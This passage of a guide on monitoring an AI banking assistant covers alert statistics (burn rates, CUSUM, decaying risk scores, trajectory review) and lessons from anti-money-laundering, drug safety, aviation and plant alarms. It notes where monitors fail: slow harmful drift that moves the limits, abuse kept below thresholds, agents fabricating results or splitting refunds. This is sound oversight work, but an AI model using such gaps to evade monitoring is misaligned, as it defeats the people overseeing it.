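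| Grouping key | Can reveal | Can hide |
|---|---|---|
| User | One customer who keeps testing the check | A fault that affects everybody slightly |
| Session | An assistant that goes wrong in one conversation | A theft spread over two days |
| Agent | One faulty assistant | A task that several agents share |
| Tool | A rise in flagged refunds | One person's activity across several tools |
| Policy version | A bad update | Harm that continues across updates |

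The same 15 flags can have different causes. If the bank has just applied a new refund policy to a tenth of its calls, the old version might flag 9 of its 900 calls (1%) and the new one 6 of its 100 (6%). A breakdown by policy version would make the fault obvious. If the extra five flags an hour came from one customer, both versions would have similar flag rates, and only a breakdown by user would reveal the source.

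Watching every combination of keys leaves too few flags in each one to tell a rise from chance. In an episode of the podcast Conversations about Software Engineering, Alex Bramley warns that the number of things to watch grows quickly once you split measurements by dimensions such as the type of client. Eight tools, five agents and three policy versions make 120 combinations, and each would get about one flag every three hours.

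*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) calculates how large a drop in accuracy must be for a monitor to detect it in conversations with AI models. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and a monitor checks its last 20 answers. The smallest drop the monitor can catch 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, is 24 percentage points. Pooling six conversations lowers that to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 5.

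The bank could therefore set alerts per tool and per policy version to find faults, and per user to find abuse. The other fields stay in the records, where an investigator can use them after an alert.

### A rate over a window

The simplest method is to divide the flags in a period by the decisions the check evaluated in that period:

rate = flagged decisions in the window ÷ evaluated decisions in the window

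On a busy payday, the number of flags may double while the flag rate stays at 1%. The rate's denominator has to leave out decisions the check never evaluated. If the check is down for half an hour, evaluates only 500 of 1,000 calls and flags 5 of them, the rate is 1%. Dividing by all 1,000 calls gives 0.5%, which makes the outage look like an improvement.

Short windows are noisy when there is little traffic. If the tool gets 50 calls at three in the morning, a single flag is 2% of them. Long windows are steadier but slower to reflect a change. Four hours after the rise from 10 to 15, the average over the past 24 hours has only reached 10.8.

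### Google's paired windows

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who keep services running, avoids this problem by using a long and a short window together. It starts from a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the failures the target allows. The burn rate is how fast the service uses up that budget. At a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three days.

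The method suits failures that software can count without a reviewer. Suppose the bank accepts that the check may fail to run on 0.1% of decisions, which allows 100 unscreened decisions a day or 3,000 in 30 days. Google's recommended starting thresholds then look like this:

| Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Budget used | Unscreened decisions | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | 60 | Page |
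| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | 150 | Page |
| 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | 300 | Ticket |
| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | 300 | Ticket |

A page interrupts the person on call immediately, while a ticket can wait until the next working day. A burn rate of 1 would use the whole budget in exactly 30 days, or 720 hours, so using 2% of the budget in one hour is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4.

The alert goes out only if the rate is too high in both windows. The long window shows that the problem is big enough to matter, and the short window shows that it is still happening. If the check fails completely at 14:00, the bank reaches 60 unscreened decisions in under a minute. If an engineer repairs it at 14:10, the one-hour average stays high until after 15:00, but the five-minute average is back to normal by 14:15, so the alert stops.

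Many monitoring tools offer a simpler rule that sends an alert if the rate stays above a limit for, say, an hour. Google advises against it because the alert for a total failure takes the full hour, as it would for a trivial one, and by then the failure has used 140% of the month's budget. Any brief recovery also resets the timer. In Google's example, a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never triggers a ten-minute rule, although each burst uses almost 12% of the budget.

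Services with little traffic need a different approach. If a service gets 10 requests an hour and one fails, the burn rate for that hour is 100 and somebody gets paged about a single failure. Google suggests combining related services, or sending artificial requests to add to the real ones. But the artificial requests may succeed while real customers' requests fail, which would hide the problem.

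Budgets also don't suit every kind of harm. The bank can plan for 100 skipped checks a day, but disclosing even a few customers' balances to strangers would be unacceptable.

### The cumulative sum

A rise from 10 flags an hour to 15 is small compared with the usual variation. Suppose the bank sends an alert whenever an hour has 20 flags or more, and the next five hours have 14, 16, 13, 17 and 15. Every count is above normal, but none reaches 20, so the bank sends no alert.

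The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries the excess over from one hour to the next. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954, and the formula is short:

S_t = max(0, S_{t-1} + x_t - k)

Here *x_t* is the number of flags this hour, *S_{t-1}* is the sum so far, and *k* is an allowance that the software subtracts every hour. The software sends an alert when the sum passes a limit, *h*. It resets any negative sum to zero because, as Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*, a negative sum only means that recent data looked normal. Without the reset, a quiet week would push the sum below zero and delay the alert for a later attack.

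The allowance lies between the normal average and the raised one that the bank wants to catch. For counts, code that Debian distributes with its statistics software uses this formula, where μ0 is the normal average and μ1 the raised one:

k = (μ1 - μ0) ÷ (ln μ1 - ln μ0)

For the refund tool, that is 5 ÷ 0.405, or about 12.3.

| Hour | Flags | Flags minus *k* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
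| 2 | 16 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.7 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 17 | 4.7 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 15 | 2.7 | 13.5 |

With a limit of 10, the alert goes out in the fourth hour. In an ordinary hour with 10 flags, the sum falls by 2.3, so it is zero most of the time. If the number of calls varies, the bank should set *k* to 1.23% of the hour's calls instead of a fixed 12.3. Otherwise the extra calls every payday will push the sum up.

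### How to choose the limit

The limit of 10 depends on how many false alarms the bank can tolerate. The average run length is the average time until the sum passes the limit even though nothing has changed. Published tables give run lengths for different averages, allowances and limits, so the bank can choose a run length and look up the limit that produces it.

Software now does the same job. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Poisson CUSUM control charts* documents a program that reproduces tables from 1985. In one entry, an average of 0.25 events per period, an allowance of 0.25 and a limit of 10 give a run length of 438 periods. Quantargo's *Find decision interval for given in-control ARL and reference value* describes a function that calculates the limit from the desired run length.

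For the refund tool, a standard approximation gives roughly these figures:

| Limit | Average time between false alarms | Average time to alert after a rise to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A day and a half | 2.5 hours |
| 10 | 12 to 13 days | 4.5 hours |
| 15 | 100 days | 6 hours |

A rule that alerts at 20 flags in one hour produces a false alarm about every 12 days and takes eight hours on average to catch a rise to 15 flags an hour. The cumulative sum, with the same rate of false alarms, catches that rise nearly twice as fast. It loses this advantage if flags jump to 30 an hour, because both methods will usually catch that in the first hour.

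There is also a guaranteed minimum, for which the bank doesn't need a table. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give a bound that works out here as:

average run length ≥ e^(*h* × ln(μ1 ÷ μ0))

With a limit of 10, the refund tool will average at least 57 hours between false alarms. The actual average is about five times higher, so a bank that relied on the 57-hour minimum would set its limit higher than necessary and get its alerts late.

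The sum can start above zero. When Knoth's program starts it about halfway to the limit, the run length in the example falls from 438 periods to 333. A higher start is useful after a repair. If the bank restarts the sum at 5 and the repair hasn't worked, the next alert comes sooner, but the bank also gets a few more false alarms.

### A risk score that fades

The refund tool produces flags every hour, but a single customer may do something notable only once a month. For users and agents, the bank can keep a score that rises with each suspicious event and fades in between. Şenol lists a related method, the exponentially weighted moving average, among the standard tools for detecting change. A simple version of the score is:

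new score = old score × 0.5^(days since the last event ÷ half-life) + points for this event

The half-life is the time the score takes to halve. Suppose it is seven days, and the bank gives 10 points for a change of phone number, 10 for a password reset, 20 for a higher transfer limit and 30 for a large transfer. The bank sends an alert when the score reaches 50.

| Event | Thief: score after the event | Honest customer: score after the event |
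|---|---|---|
| Phone number changed | 10 | 10 |
| Password reset | 19 (next day) | 11 (three weeks later) |
| Transfer limit raised | 39 (same day) | 21 (three weeks later) |
| Large transfer | 69 (same day) | 33 (three weeks later) |

Although the check allowed each of the thief's steps, the score passes 50 before the money leaves, provided the bank calculates the score before making the transfer.

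The point values are set by judgement, so the bank should test them on past cases. Some customers will score high for innocent reasons. For example, a business that makes one large transfer every day would settle at a score of about 318. The bank can give points only for events that are unusual for that customer, although this requires a record of what is usual. It also has to score each event only once, even if three checks flag it.

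### Review of a whole trajectory

Some patterns depend on the meaning and order of the steps. For example, an assistant might split a £140 refund into two payments of £70, each of which is permitted. Surapani and colleagues list seven requirements for controlling what agents may do, and existing mechanisms do worst at limiting the combined effect of permitted calls. Checking each call separately can't detect such violations, so they are found only in a later audit.

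A second model can do that audit soon after the task ends. The software collects every record with the same task identifier, puts them in order and gives them to the second model with the policy. The prompt should ask a specific question, such as whether the agent made several payments for one claim, and the model should name the steps its answer relies on. Software can then confirm that those steps exist before a person reads the case.

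*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) measured how well one such reviewer works. On 161 prompts with known answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. It caught every agent that had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the cases in which an agent had received corrupted content. A monitor based on cumulative sums caught all of those corrupted-content cases and takes much less compute. If the bank reviewed 10,000 tasks a day, a 5% false-positive rate would mean about 500 false alerts a day. It is therefore better for the reviewer's verdict to add points to a risk score than to trigger an alert by itself.

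Simple software checks did better than the cheap monitor. Dubey's software recalculated each agent's total from the tool results it had received and confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together, the two checks caught 96% of failures, with no false positives in 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 17% of healthy runs. Refunds, like these tasks, have a total that software can recalculate, so the bank can add up the payments for each claim before paying for a model to read anything.

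A reviewer also shouldn't treat consistent answers as evidence of accuracy. In Şenol's 100-turn conversations, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, while the similarity score for its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model had settled on wrong figures and repeated them. A reviewer needs the ledger as well as the conversation, because an assistant can be coherent while using the wrong balance.

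### Clustering across accounts

Suppose 40 customers each ask once for £18 that a cash machine supposedly failed to pay out. No customer has a pattern. If all 40 later send the money to the same outside account, grouping by that account is enough to find them. Clustering is for cases in which no single field connects the accounts but several weak similarities do:

1. The software describes each account by a set of features, such as its age, the device, the time of the request and the wording.
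2. It calculates how different each pair of accounts is. Sharing a popular phone model should count for little, and sharing a rare one for more.
3. It puts accounts that are very close together into one group.
4. It compares the group with ordinary customers, for example by its rate of refund claims.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) apply the same idea to AI agents in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*. They ask every agent the same questions, turn the answers into lists of numbers, and place agents with similar answers close together on a map. A monitor can then track how the whole map changes over time.

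50,000 customers make 1.25 billion pairs, so the bank would first select accounts that share something uncommon and compare only those. Many clusters will be innocent, because families share devices, students share addresses, and a real fault in one cash machine will produce dozens of similar complaints on the same day. The bank should therefore look at the accounts in a cluster, but shouldn't freeze them just for being in it.

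### Delay against false alarms

Detection delay is the time between the start of a harmful pattern and the alert about it. Lowering the limit in any of these methods shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* points out that nobody can have perfect precision, perfect recall, instant detection and instant reset at once without getting more alerts than they can handle.

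For the cumulative sum, the exchange is fairly generous. Halme and Koivunen show that when false alarms are rare, the shortest possible average delay grows in proportion to:

log(run length) ÷ *I*

*I* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how different the data looks after the change. For a rise from 10 flags an hour to 15, it is about 1.08 per hour, so the bank can halve its false alarms by waiting about 40 minutes longer. For a rise from 10 to 11, *I* is more than 20 times smaller. The sum that detects a rise to 15 in four and a half hours would need between two and three days to detect a rise to 11.

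Waiting for evidence works only if the pattern lasts long enough. Dubey compared a monitor that accumulates evidence with one that evaluates each step of an agent's task by itself. The accumulating monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher when at least nine steps remained after the failure began, but only 9 points higher when three or fewer remained. In a collection of agent runs assembled by other researchers, 61% of the failures ended within three steps, and neither monitor caught any of those. The bank needs a check that acts on individual steps to handle such short failures.

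### Watching thousands of users at once

Even if false alarms are rare for each customer, the bank can still get several a day across all its customers. If it runs a separate sum for each of 50,000 customers, and each sum produces a false alarm once in ten years on average, the bank will get about 14 false alarms a day. To get only one a week in total, it would have to set each customer's limit to produce a false alarm about once in 960 years.

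The bank also can't tell from a long run length what share of its alerts are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) show why in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*. If no customer's behaviour has changed, the first alert is false whether it comes after a day or a decade, and at that point 100% of the bank's alerts are false.

They propose limiting the error in proportion to how long the monitoring lasts. If the bank accepts that 10% of the customers it reports may be false alarms and expects to monitor for 100 days, it sets the level at 0.1% per day. One of their procedures also lowers the threshold for every customer when the evidence is strong for several at once, so an attack on many accounts makes each affected account easier to identify.

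The bank can also pool the evidence across streams and test only whether any of them has changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas note that a pooled alarm can come sooner because it doesn't require identifying which stream changed. The bank could use a pooled alarm for the refund tool and look for the customers responsible after it goes off. For individual customers, it could drop the limit and have a reviewer check the 20 highest risk scores each week. That keeps the workload fixed, but when more than 20 customers need review in a week, some will have to wait.

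### What do pattern alerts miss?

Slow changes are hard to catch when the baseline moves with the data. If flags grow by 2% a week, no week looks unusual next to the one before, but after a year there are 2.8 times as many flags per week. Comparing every week with a fixed month catches the growth, but the alert also goes off whenever the bank gains customers or adds a product.

Helm and colleagues tested both approaches on five simulated agents that learned from each other. With fixed limits, the monitor raised repeated alarms about ordinary learning, but these mostly stopped when the limits were based on the previous 200 steps. They then made one agent turn harmful. The monitor with moving limits easily detected the change when it took 10 steps. When it took 800, the limits moved along with it, so the system stayed largely inside them even though the other agents' accuracy fell and didn't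 recover. Helm and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that every monitor has to trade false alarms about ordinary learning against missing slow, harmful changes. The bank can use both kinds of limit, with a moving baseline for daily alerts and a fixed one for a comparison every few months.

Activity spread over many accounts stays below every per-user limit. Clustering helps detect it if the accounts have something in common, and grouping by tool helps if the total is large enough. People avoiding detection may try to stay below the limits or make their accounts look unrelated, so the bank should keep its thresholds confidential and use more than one grouping key.

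The baseline may also have been bad from the start. If a fraud ring was already at work when the bank measured its 10 flags an hour, the sum counts the ring's activity as normal. Şenol ran into an extreme case of this, in which the models' accuracy collapsed within the first 20 turns, before the detectors had a healthy period to compare with. No calculation on the same data can fix this, so somebody has to read a sample of the decisions from the baseline period, including allowed ones, before the bank accepts it as normal.

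Baselines also go out of date. Dubey calibrated a monitor on one family of models and used it on another family doing the same tasks. The monitor did no better than chance at telling failures from healthy runs, and it raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy ones. It worked well again after Dubey recalibrated it on the new family. The bank should expect to remeasure its baselines whenever it changes the model behind the assistant.

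### Who gets the alert, and when?

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* separates problems that should interrupt somebody from those that aren't serious enough. The bank could use three levels:

| Level | When somebody reads it | Example | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | Within minutes | The check has stopped running on many decisions | Engineer on call |
| Ticket | Next working day | The sum for the refund tool has passed 10 | Head of the refund team |
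| Digest | Weekly | The 20 customers with the highest risk scores | Fraud analyst |

The refund alert can be a ticket because the check is blocking everything it flags. If the team finds that harmful refunds are also getting through, the alert becomes a page. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* accepts only pages and tickets as ways to get a person to act, which is a reason for caution about digests, since people skim them. A digest suits cases that somebody has set aside time to review, and it needs an owner as much as a page does.

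The owner should be a named person with a deputy, and must have the authority to act on an alert. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists possible responses to an alarm: recalibrating the system, switching to a fallback, auditing the system, sending cases to people or suspending a feature. The head of the refund team can't do much about an alert if only another department may pause the tool.

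For the refund alert, the owner would first break down the 15 flags by policy version and by user. If neither explains the rise, a billing fault may have led the bank to charge many customers twice. The owner then records the cause and the response, so that the next person to get this alert can see how often it has pointed to a real problem.

A sudden failure can exceed the limits of three of Google's alerting windows at once, so a rule should suppress the duplicates. Without one, the engineer gets three pages about the same problem.

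### Testing an alert before relying on it

The bank can run the cumulative sum over the past 90 days of records before it sends any alerts. With a limit of 10, it should see about seven false alarms. If it sees 30, the table of run lengths doesn't fit the data, probably because the table assumes that flags are independent, while real flags come in bursts. The bank then has to raise the limit or adjust for the time of day. It should choose the limit on one period and test it on another, because a limit that fits one period very closely may reflect chance events in that period.

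Past incidents show how long a monitor would have taken to raise an alarm, but there may be very few of them. Quiet periods are also weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate than they seem. Şenol calculates that a monitor that raises no alarm in 12 healthy test streams could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 22%.

An alert that has never gone off may be broken. One of the detectors that Şenol tested never raised an alarm because the code left out part of the formula. Another couldn't raise one before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34. The bank should therefore test its alerts, for example by using a test account for one evening to send five extra requests an hour that the check will flag. The test passes only if the right person gets the alert and knows what to do with it. The test requests need a label in the records so that they aren't counted in next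 month's baseline.

These tests show that an alert can go off, but they don't measure how well it finds real problems. Dubey inserted failures into agents' runs, including loops and tool errors, and the monitors caught many of them. When failures arose naturally, monitors calibrated in advance caught one of three fabricated results and ranked failed runs no better than chance.

### Joining what different teams know

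Suppose a customer's account has a login from a new device, three flagged refund requests and one disputed payment. The security team sees only the login, the team that runs the assistant sees only the flags, and the fraud team sees only the dispute. None of these is enough for an alert on its own, so no team acts.

If all three teams add their points to the same risk score, the customer may exceed the limit. A shared score requires comparable clocks and an identifier that all three systems store, such as the keyed hash of the account number. Each team can send an event type, a time and a number of points, and hold back the underlying evidence until an investigator asks for it.

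Many companies couldn't do this for their AI agents today. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. The bank also needs one owner for the combined alert, because if it goes to all three teams, each may assume another is dealing with it.

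## How do regulated industries look for patterns?

Banks, drug regulators, airlines and chemical plants have spent decades looking for patterns in events that are mostly harmless. Anti-money-laundering teams can test whether an alert threshold is set at the right level. Drug regulators can compare medicines without knowing how many people take them. Airlines learn from flights on which nothing went wrong, and chemical plants limit how many alarms one person gets.

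### Money laundering and the threshold test

US banks must file a report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Somebody with $27,000 to deposit can avoid the report by bringing in $9,000 on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. This crime is called structuring, and banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect it.

When a customer splits cash into smaller deposits to avoid reporting rules, which is called structuring, each deposit looks ordinary, so the bank has to add them up. CLA's *BSA/AML Webinar Part II* (2018), a training presentation from an accounting firm, quotes a penalty notice that FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, issued to Foster Bank. The bank kept a log of large cash transactions, but the log couldn't show a customer's activity over several days, so managers couldn't tell whether the customer was structuring.

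Most banks use scenario rules, which describe a known laundering method in terms that software can check, such as three cash deposits of $7,000 to $10,000 within a week. Some also look for behaviour that is unusual for the customer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) against U.S. Bank, one of the country's largest, describes software that did both. Besides running the rules, it scored transactions every month by how unexpected they were, added up each customer's scores and sent alerts about the highest totals. These totals are much like the risk score for the assistant's customers.

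An alert from such a rule is only a reason to investigate. A restaurant may legitimately take $9,500 in cash every Saturday. US guidance from October 2025 confirms that amounts near $10,000 aren't suspicious in themselves, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's summary, *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity*.

Suppose a rule sends an alert when a customer's cash deposits, each under $10,000, total $25,000 in a week. To find out whether $25,000 is the right threshold, the bank can review cases on both sides of it. Protiviti's *Tuning suspicious transaction monitoring scenarios* describes how consultants change the threshold in a separate copy of the system, generate the alerts it would have produced and have people review them. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* calls the review of cases below the threshold a below-the-line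 test.

Suppose 600 customers had weekly totals between $20,000 and $25,000 last quarter, and investigators review 100 of them at random. If one of the 100 deserves a report, lowering the threshold from $25,000 to $20,000 would mean 600 more reviews a quarter for about six reports. If 20 do, the bank is missing about 120 reports a quarter. If hardly any of the customers with totals between $25,000 and $30,000 deserved a report, the bank can consider raising the threshold.

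The test needs data on customers who raised no alert, so a bank that stored only alerts couldn't run it.

### What U.S. Bank's tests found

From 2007 to April 2012, U.S. Bank ran below-threshold tests, which reviewed transactions that fell just short of triggering an alert. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank's staff concluded in November 2011 that half of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. This means that the threshold was far too high, though not that half of all unreviewed transactions were suspicious, because the sample came from just below the threshold.

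Some employees wanted to lower it. The bank stopped the tests instead.

The bank had set its alert threshold by workload. The software produced a fixed number of alerts each month, and six of its 22 scenario rules had their own caps, so a customer with a high score did not trigger an alert if enough others scored higher. At one point the bank had about 30 investigators for more than $340 billion in assets. In a review of wire transfers from June 2013, the software had raised alerts on over 57,000 customers, some of them possibly duplicates, and the bank had examined fewer than 100.

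A second rule made this worse. Once an account had triggered a scenario alert, it couldn't trigger another for 90 days, even if the first alert had led to a report. A limited review of three scenarios found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been productive. When the bank eventually reviewed part of the period, it filed more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million. FinCEN fined the bank $185 million.

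The assistant's bank could easily make the same mistakes. Its weekly list of the 20 customers with the highest risk scores also caps how many customers are reviewed. The reviewer should read a few cases from places 21 to 60 as well, and if many of those need action, 20 is too few. A rule that suppresses duplicate alerts should apply only to alerts about the same problem, and should stop applying if the customer's score keeps rising.

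Below-threshold tests find only cases that almost triggered an alert. They miss laundering methods that no scenario describes, because those get low scores. U.S. Bank also let people who weren't customers send money through Western Union at its branches, and it never fed those transfers into the monitoring software, so no threshold test could have found them. A later review of six months of transfers uncovered over $12 million in suspicious transactions. Because of these gaps, the assistant's bank needs its random sample of allowed decisions, and it should check that every tool's records reach the monitor.

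### How many money-laundering alerts are false?

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives figures for one small bank. In 2018 the bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, opened 60 investigations and filed nine reports, or about one report for every 780 alerts. The bank was one of 11 that GAO chose as case studies, so its figures aren't an average.

Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, has published a paper that puts the false-positive rate at roughly 70% to 95% and the share of alerts that lead to a report at 2% to 10%, but warns that such data is hard to collect. The rates also depend on what counts as false. An alert that leads a bank to ask a customer for more documents may be useful even if no report follows, and a report is only a suspicion, which may be wrong.

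### The proportional reporting ratio

Doctors and patients report suspected harm from drugs to a medicines regulator. The regulator's database therefore omits people who took a drug without trouble, much as a log of only blocked decisions omits the ones that were allowed.

The proportional reporting ratio gets around this by comparing one drug's reports with the reports about other drugs. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed it on the UK's Yellow Card database. Here is an invented example:

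| | Liver injury | All other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about drug X | *a* = 20 | *b* = 380 |
| Reports about all other drugs | *c* = 1,000 | *d* = 99,000 |

The formula is:

ratio = [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)]

Liver injury appears in 20 of the 400 reports about drug X (5%) and in 1,000 of the 100,000 reports about other drugs (1%), so the ratio of the two percentages is 5.

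A high ratio can come from very few reports, so Evans and colleagues set three minimum criteria for a signal: at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if the drug and the reaction had nothing to do with each other. In its simplest form, with *N* as the total number of reports, it is:

chi-squared = *N* × (*ad* − *bc*)² ÷ [(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

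For drug X this is about 63, far above the minimum. A new drug with 20 reports, two of them about liver injury, would have a ratio of 10 but would fail the test because two cases are too few.

Drug X may still be harmless to the liver. Perhaps doctors prescribe it for a disease that damages the liver anyway, or a newspaper article led patients to report liver trouble. The ratio can also change when the number of reports about other reactions changes. If 200 of drug X's reports were about nausea and the maker fixes that with a new coating, future batches will contain 20 liver injuries in 200 reports instead of 400, and the ratio will double to 10.

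When Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 newly marketed drugs, they got 481 signals. About 70% were reactions already known to doctors, which shows that the method finds real problems. Another 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and only the remaining 17% were possible discoveries that needed further evaluation.

EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, uses the ratio for regular screening and calls the results "signals of disproportionate reporting". The name is good because it means only that the reports are out of proportion.

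EMA has also tested whether the method is worth the work. It ran the screening retrospectively on data about 191 products, for which regulators had added 532 adverse reactions, to see whether regulators could have begun investigating earlier. It also counted the extra signals someone would have had to investigate. The assistant's bank could evaluate a new pattern alert the same way, by measuring the time it would have saved on known incidents and the work it would have created.

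### Comparing two versions of the assistant's model

Suppose the bank gives a tenth of its traffic to a new version of the assistant's model for ten days. One kind of flag marks replies that may disclose another customer's balance. The table shows two ways the trial could turn out:

| | Old version | New version, if it discloses more | New version, if only its other flags fall |
|---|---|---|---|
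| Decisions | 900,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| All flags | 9,000 | 1,000 | 333 |
| Disclosure flags | 180 | 60 | 20 |
| Disclosure flags as a share of all flags | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Reporting ratio against the old version | | 3 | 3 |
| Disclosure flags per 100,000 decisions | 20 | 60 | 20 |

Both possible results meet all three criteria, with chi-squared values of about 61 and 25, but only one is cause for concern. In the last column, the new version triggers disclosure flags exactly as often as the old one. These flags make up a larger share only because the new version triggers fewer flags of other kinds.

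The last row of the table distinguishes the two. The bank can calculate that figure because it records allowed decisions, which provide the denominator that drug regulators lack. The bank should therefore compare flags per decision and use the reporting ratio only when it has no totals. A supplier that sells the same assistant to 30 banks and hears from them only when something goes wrong would need the ratio because, like the regulators, it has no totals.

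Even a threefold rise in flags per decision doesn't prove that the new version discloses more balances. Its wording might trigger more false flags. The rise could also come from a difference in customers if the bank tried the new version first on those who use the balance tool a lot, so the bank should assign customers to the two versions at random. Staff then have to read the 60 flagged replies. They should also read a sample of allowed ones, because the check may miss a larger share of the new version's disclosures than of the old one's.

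A chi-squared value of 4 or more comes up by chance a little under 5% of the time. With 200 kinds of flag, about nine would reach it even if the two versions behaved identically, though the other two criteria would remove many of those.

### Flight data from uneventful flights

Every airliner carries a crash-resistant recorder, which investigators read after an accident. Many airlines also collect data from ordinary flights, under voluntary programmes known as flight operational quality assurance. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration that is still in force, describes how they work. A second recorder stores readings from the aircraft's sensors, sometimes more than 2,000 of them. Mechanics typically retrieve the data every 3 to 20 days, and software on the ground analyses it.

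The software can look for exceedances, which are readings beyond a set limit. The FAA's examples include a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute during an approach and a roll of more than 45 degrees. Limits can have levels, so an airline might only count rolls of 45 degrees but contact the crew about a roll of 60. Somebody also has to confirm that an exceedance is real, because an aircraft that strays from one runway's guidance beam may be correctly changing to a parallel runway.

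The software can also take the same measurement on every flight, such as the highest speed on final approach, and track how the values are distributed. This can reveal a change long before exceedances do. Suppose an airline makes 1,000 approaches a month to one airport, where the speed limit on final approach is 160 knots. The highest speeds follow a bell curve with an average of 140 knots and a standard deviation of 6. An average month then has 0.4 exceedances. If crews start to fly two knots faster, that rises to 1.4, an increase nobody would notice. But the average speed of 1,000 approaches varies by only about 0.2 knots by chance, so a two-knot rise is unmistakable.

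According to the FAA, data from many flights has been more useful for finding the causes of systemic problems than detailed data from one. For instance, an analyst might compare descent rates by airport and aircraft type and find that every type descends too fast at one airport. The likely cause would then be the airport's approach procedure rather than the pilots. The Uganda Civil Aviation Authority advises airlines to combine how often an event happens with how severe it could be, and to ask which risks would become unacceptable if the trend continued.

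The assistant's bank can measure every decision too. A rise in the average risk score for allowed refunds from 0.18 to 0.22 can reveal a change even if the number of scores above 0.60 hardly moves. The bank could also track the average refund and the number of tool calls per task. However, a risk score is a model's estimate rather than a physical measurement like airspeed, so the average may jump when an engineer updates the check, even if the assistant behaves exactly as before. The bank can therefore compare scores only within one version of the check.

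There is more evidence that such programmes change how pilots fly than that they prevent accidents. Airline accidents are too rare for one airline to measure a reduction, but exceedances are common enough to count. At one operator of Learjet 60s, exceedances fell between 2006 and 2010 after pilots began to get quarterly reports. They also declined over the programme as a whole, so the reports may not explain the whole drop.

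### Protecting the crews

Pilots have an obvious reason to dislike a device that records each of their mistakes. The FAA therefore describes several protections:

- The software hides information that could identify a crew early in its processing.
- One person, the gatekeeper, can restore the link to a flight for a limited time. This is usually a working captain whom the pilots' union has chosen.
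- Nobody contacts a pilot about an event without the gatekeeper's agreement.
- If the FAA has approved an airline's programme, it doesn't use the data to punish the airline or its pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) also keeps data the agency receives from these programmes out of public view. This makes airlines more willing to share the data, but outsiders can't check what the airlines and the regulator do with it.

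The people who work with an AI assistant have careers to protect, including the reviewer who approved a £140 refund in two seconds. If her manager uses the records to rank staff, reviewers will learn to game them, and the bank will find it harder to spot a badly designed approval screen. A gatekeeper the reviewers trust could hold the names, so that analysts can study review times without them and ask for a name only when they need to talk to the person.

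The bank can't promise a staff member that nobody will ever identify her, because a customer may dispute the refund and a court may want the record. Airlines partly avoid this conflict by keeping the crash recorder separate from the voluntary programme. The bank could also run its analysis on a copy without staff names, and keep the names in the audit trail for complaints and fraud cases.

### Alarm limits in process plants

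An operator in a refinery's control room may be responsible for thousands of measurements, and adding an alarm to each costs almost nothing. *Alarm Systems* (2024) and the American standard ISA-18.2 both explain how to avoid adding too many. *Alarm Systems* is the fourth edition of Publication 191 from EEMUA, a British-based association of companies that run industrial plants.

Their main rule defines what counts as an alarm. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics*, guidance from the chemical engineers' professional body that draws on both documents, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. Siemens' *Alarm management* (2021) states that an alarm shouldn't exist if the operator doesn't need to respond.

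The guidance also limits the number of alarms per operator. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, compares EEMUA's recommendations with what plants actually had:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Most alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Alarms that remain active, on average | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
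| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The daily target of one alarm every ten minutes is achievable. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), a study of 37 operators' consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants, found that about a third met it in normal operation and about another quarter had one or two alarms every ten minutes. These figures exclude emergencies, when most alarms arrive. IChemE calls more than ten alarms in ten minutes an alarm flood, a rate at which an operator can no longer keep up.

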